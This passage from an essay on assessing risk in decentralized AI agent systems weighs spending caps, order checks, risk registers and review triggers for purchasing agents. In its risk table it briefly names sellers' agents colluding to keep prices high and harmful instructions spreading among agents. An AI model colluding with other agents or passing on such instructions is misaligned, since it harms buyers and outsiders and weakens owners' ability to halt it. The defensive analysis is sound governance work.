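| Open internet | 24 hours | €96,000 | €5,000 |

The cases differ only in how long it takes to stop the fault. Each agent loses €400 an hour, so the cap takes effect after an hour and a quarter. Under one owner, the agents stop long before then, so the cap makes no difference. On the open internet, it prevents about 95 percent of the loss.

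The times are assumptions, and an owner will sometimes be slower. OpenAI's targets for noticing a serious problem, investigating it and halting its research models add up to about 61 minutes. At that speed, the single owner would lose about €4,070, ten times the figure in the table. The assessor should therefore use the time from the rehearsal instead of an estimate.

The cap is also harder to apply than it appears in the table, because software can track what an agent spends but can't identify which orders are worthless. If a tenth of orders are bad, a €5,000 spending limit holds each agent's loss to €500. If the fault worsens and half the orders are bad, the same limit allows a loss of €2,500 per agent, or €25,000 in total.

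A stricter method is to limit the total value of each agent's unchecked orders. With a limit of €500, an agent can have two €200 orders waiting at a time. To keep placing 20 orders an hour, it would need a person or a reliable program to check each order within 6 minutes. If the agent stops at the first bad order, the company loses at most €400, as long as the checks are right. The company gets a firmer guarantee but has to pay for checking every order.

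Somebody also has to make every owner use the cap. One company can do this for its own agents, and a marketplace can make it a condition of trading. On the open internet it is voluntary. If six of the ten owners adopt the cap and four don't, the total loss is

6 × €500 + 4 × €9,600 = €41,400.

The six careful owners limit their own losses, but the other four still lose €38,400.

### What the calculation leaves out

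The calculation covers only the buyers' money, but the worst harm may fall on other people. The buyers' combined cap of €5,000 represents 25 worthless orders. If one of those orders forces a hospital to close a ward, as in the filter shortage, the hospital could lose €50,000, ten times the cap. A limit on the buyers' losses would not account for this, so the assessor needs a separate estimate of the harm to outsiders, and perhaps a separate limit, such as a maximum share of a supplier's stock that the agents can buy.

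A spending cap won't stop harms that don't involve spending, such as an agent sending a confidential price list to the wrong supplier.

Stopping the agents also costs money. The ten agents place 180 good orders an hour, or 4,320 a day. If the company stops them for a day to find the fault, and each late order costs €2, it loses €8,640, which is more than the cap allows the agents to lose on bad orders. A company that can go back to ordering by hand can stop its agents much more easily.

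The calculation also assumes that losses grow at a steady rate. They could grow much faster if the faulty agents pass the problem to others. If 1,000 companies use agents with the same fault and the same cap, those agents could all stop buying at about the same time. Their suppliers would then lose many customers at once, along with the nine in ten orders that were good.

### Naming who can act on what remains

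A company's risk register usually gives each risk an owner. In a decentralized system, the person named may have no power over the other side of a link, so the register should name whoever can act and what they can do. Reid and colleagues classify controls in much this way, by whether the company, a shared agreement or shared infrastructure can apply them. For the purchasing agents, part of the register might look like this:

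| Remaining risk | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The company's agents place bad orders | The company | Lower the cap or halt the agents |
| Sellers' agents keep prices high together | The marketplace or a competition regulator | Audit prices and penalise sellers |
| Several companies' agents buy up scarce stock | The supplier | Ration what each buyer can order |
| A harmful instruction spreads among strangers' agents | Each owner for its own agents; nobody for all of them | Filter messages or disconnect |

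The supplier in the third row may never have considered itself responsible for the buyers' agents, but it can ration its stock without knowing anything about them. Rationing takes little effort and solves a problem that no buyer can solve alone.

An entry of "nobody" is also useful because it means the company can't rely on anyone else to limit the damage. The company then has to cut the link, reduce its exposure or decide whether to accept the risk. IMDA leaves the decision to accept a risk to the organisation deploying the agent, which is reasonable when that organisation would bear the loss, but the company can't accept a risk on the hospital's behalf. If the harm would fall on outsiders and nobody can prevent it, the company needs a stronger reason to deploy than its own willingness to take the risk.

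### Deciding when to reassess

A fixed yearly review is too slow for a system whose members can change in a day. IMDA recommends a review after events such as a new model, a changed tool, unusual behaviour or a new legal requirement. A decentralized system also needs a review when it gains a new kind of counterparty or a new link. Software can help by regularly comparing the agents' actual connections with the map.

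The company can't repeat the whole assessment for every new agent it meets on the open internet. It could instead set a threshold for repeating it, such as the first deal in a new governance tier or the first day unfamiliar agents account for more than a tenth of its orders.

IMDA suggests a lighter review for small changes, such as refinements to an agent's instructions, and a full review for a new model. This saves effort but may miss large effects from small changes in wording. Reid and colleagues warn that changing the wording of a prompt can amount to testing a different agent. In the medical experiment, a remark about the senior doctor's experience reversed two agents' answers. A company could keep the lighter review and also run a short set of group tests after every change.

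### Whether the effort is worthwhile

The most obvious objection to thorough testing is its cost. A tester who tries four group sizes and five kinds of fault, with 600 runs of each combination, needs 12,000 runs. At €2 per run, that costs €24,000, which would make little sense for agents that can lose at most €5,000 and can't harm anyone else. With 30 runs of each combination, testing would cost €1,200 and could still find the common failures. The company should therefore set its limits before it decides how much to test, because a tight and reliable limit can replace a good deal of testing.

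Another objection is that few companies have such systems, so assessing them takes time away from more common problems, such as unreliable single agents. This is a good reason to do the quick steps first. A company can often map its links and find their tiers in a few days. If it has one agent with no connection to anyone else's, it can stop there and do an ordinary assessment.

Companies could also keep meshes out of high-stakes work. Existing guidance partly supports this. Reid and colleagues advise companies to consider whether a fixed workflow could do the job instead of an autonomous agent, and IMDA advises against using the personal agent OpenClaw unmodified in systems that handle sensitive data or payments. IMDA also gives the example of Bank of Singapore, where agents follow a set workflow to extract information from customers' financial documents and draft reports on the source of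 the customers' wealth, while people make the decisions. The bank gets much of the benefit of agents without having them negotiate with unknown parties.

A ban is the right choice when a failure could cause serious and irreversible harm to others and nobody could stop the whole system in time. More testing wouldn't give anyone the authority to stop it. But for routine purchases under a tight limit, a ban would give up useful work to prevent losses the company could easily afford.

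Even a company that bans meshes needs part of the procedure, because customers and suppliers can bring their own agents. It needs to know which of its services those agents can reach and limit what they can gain from each one.
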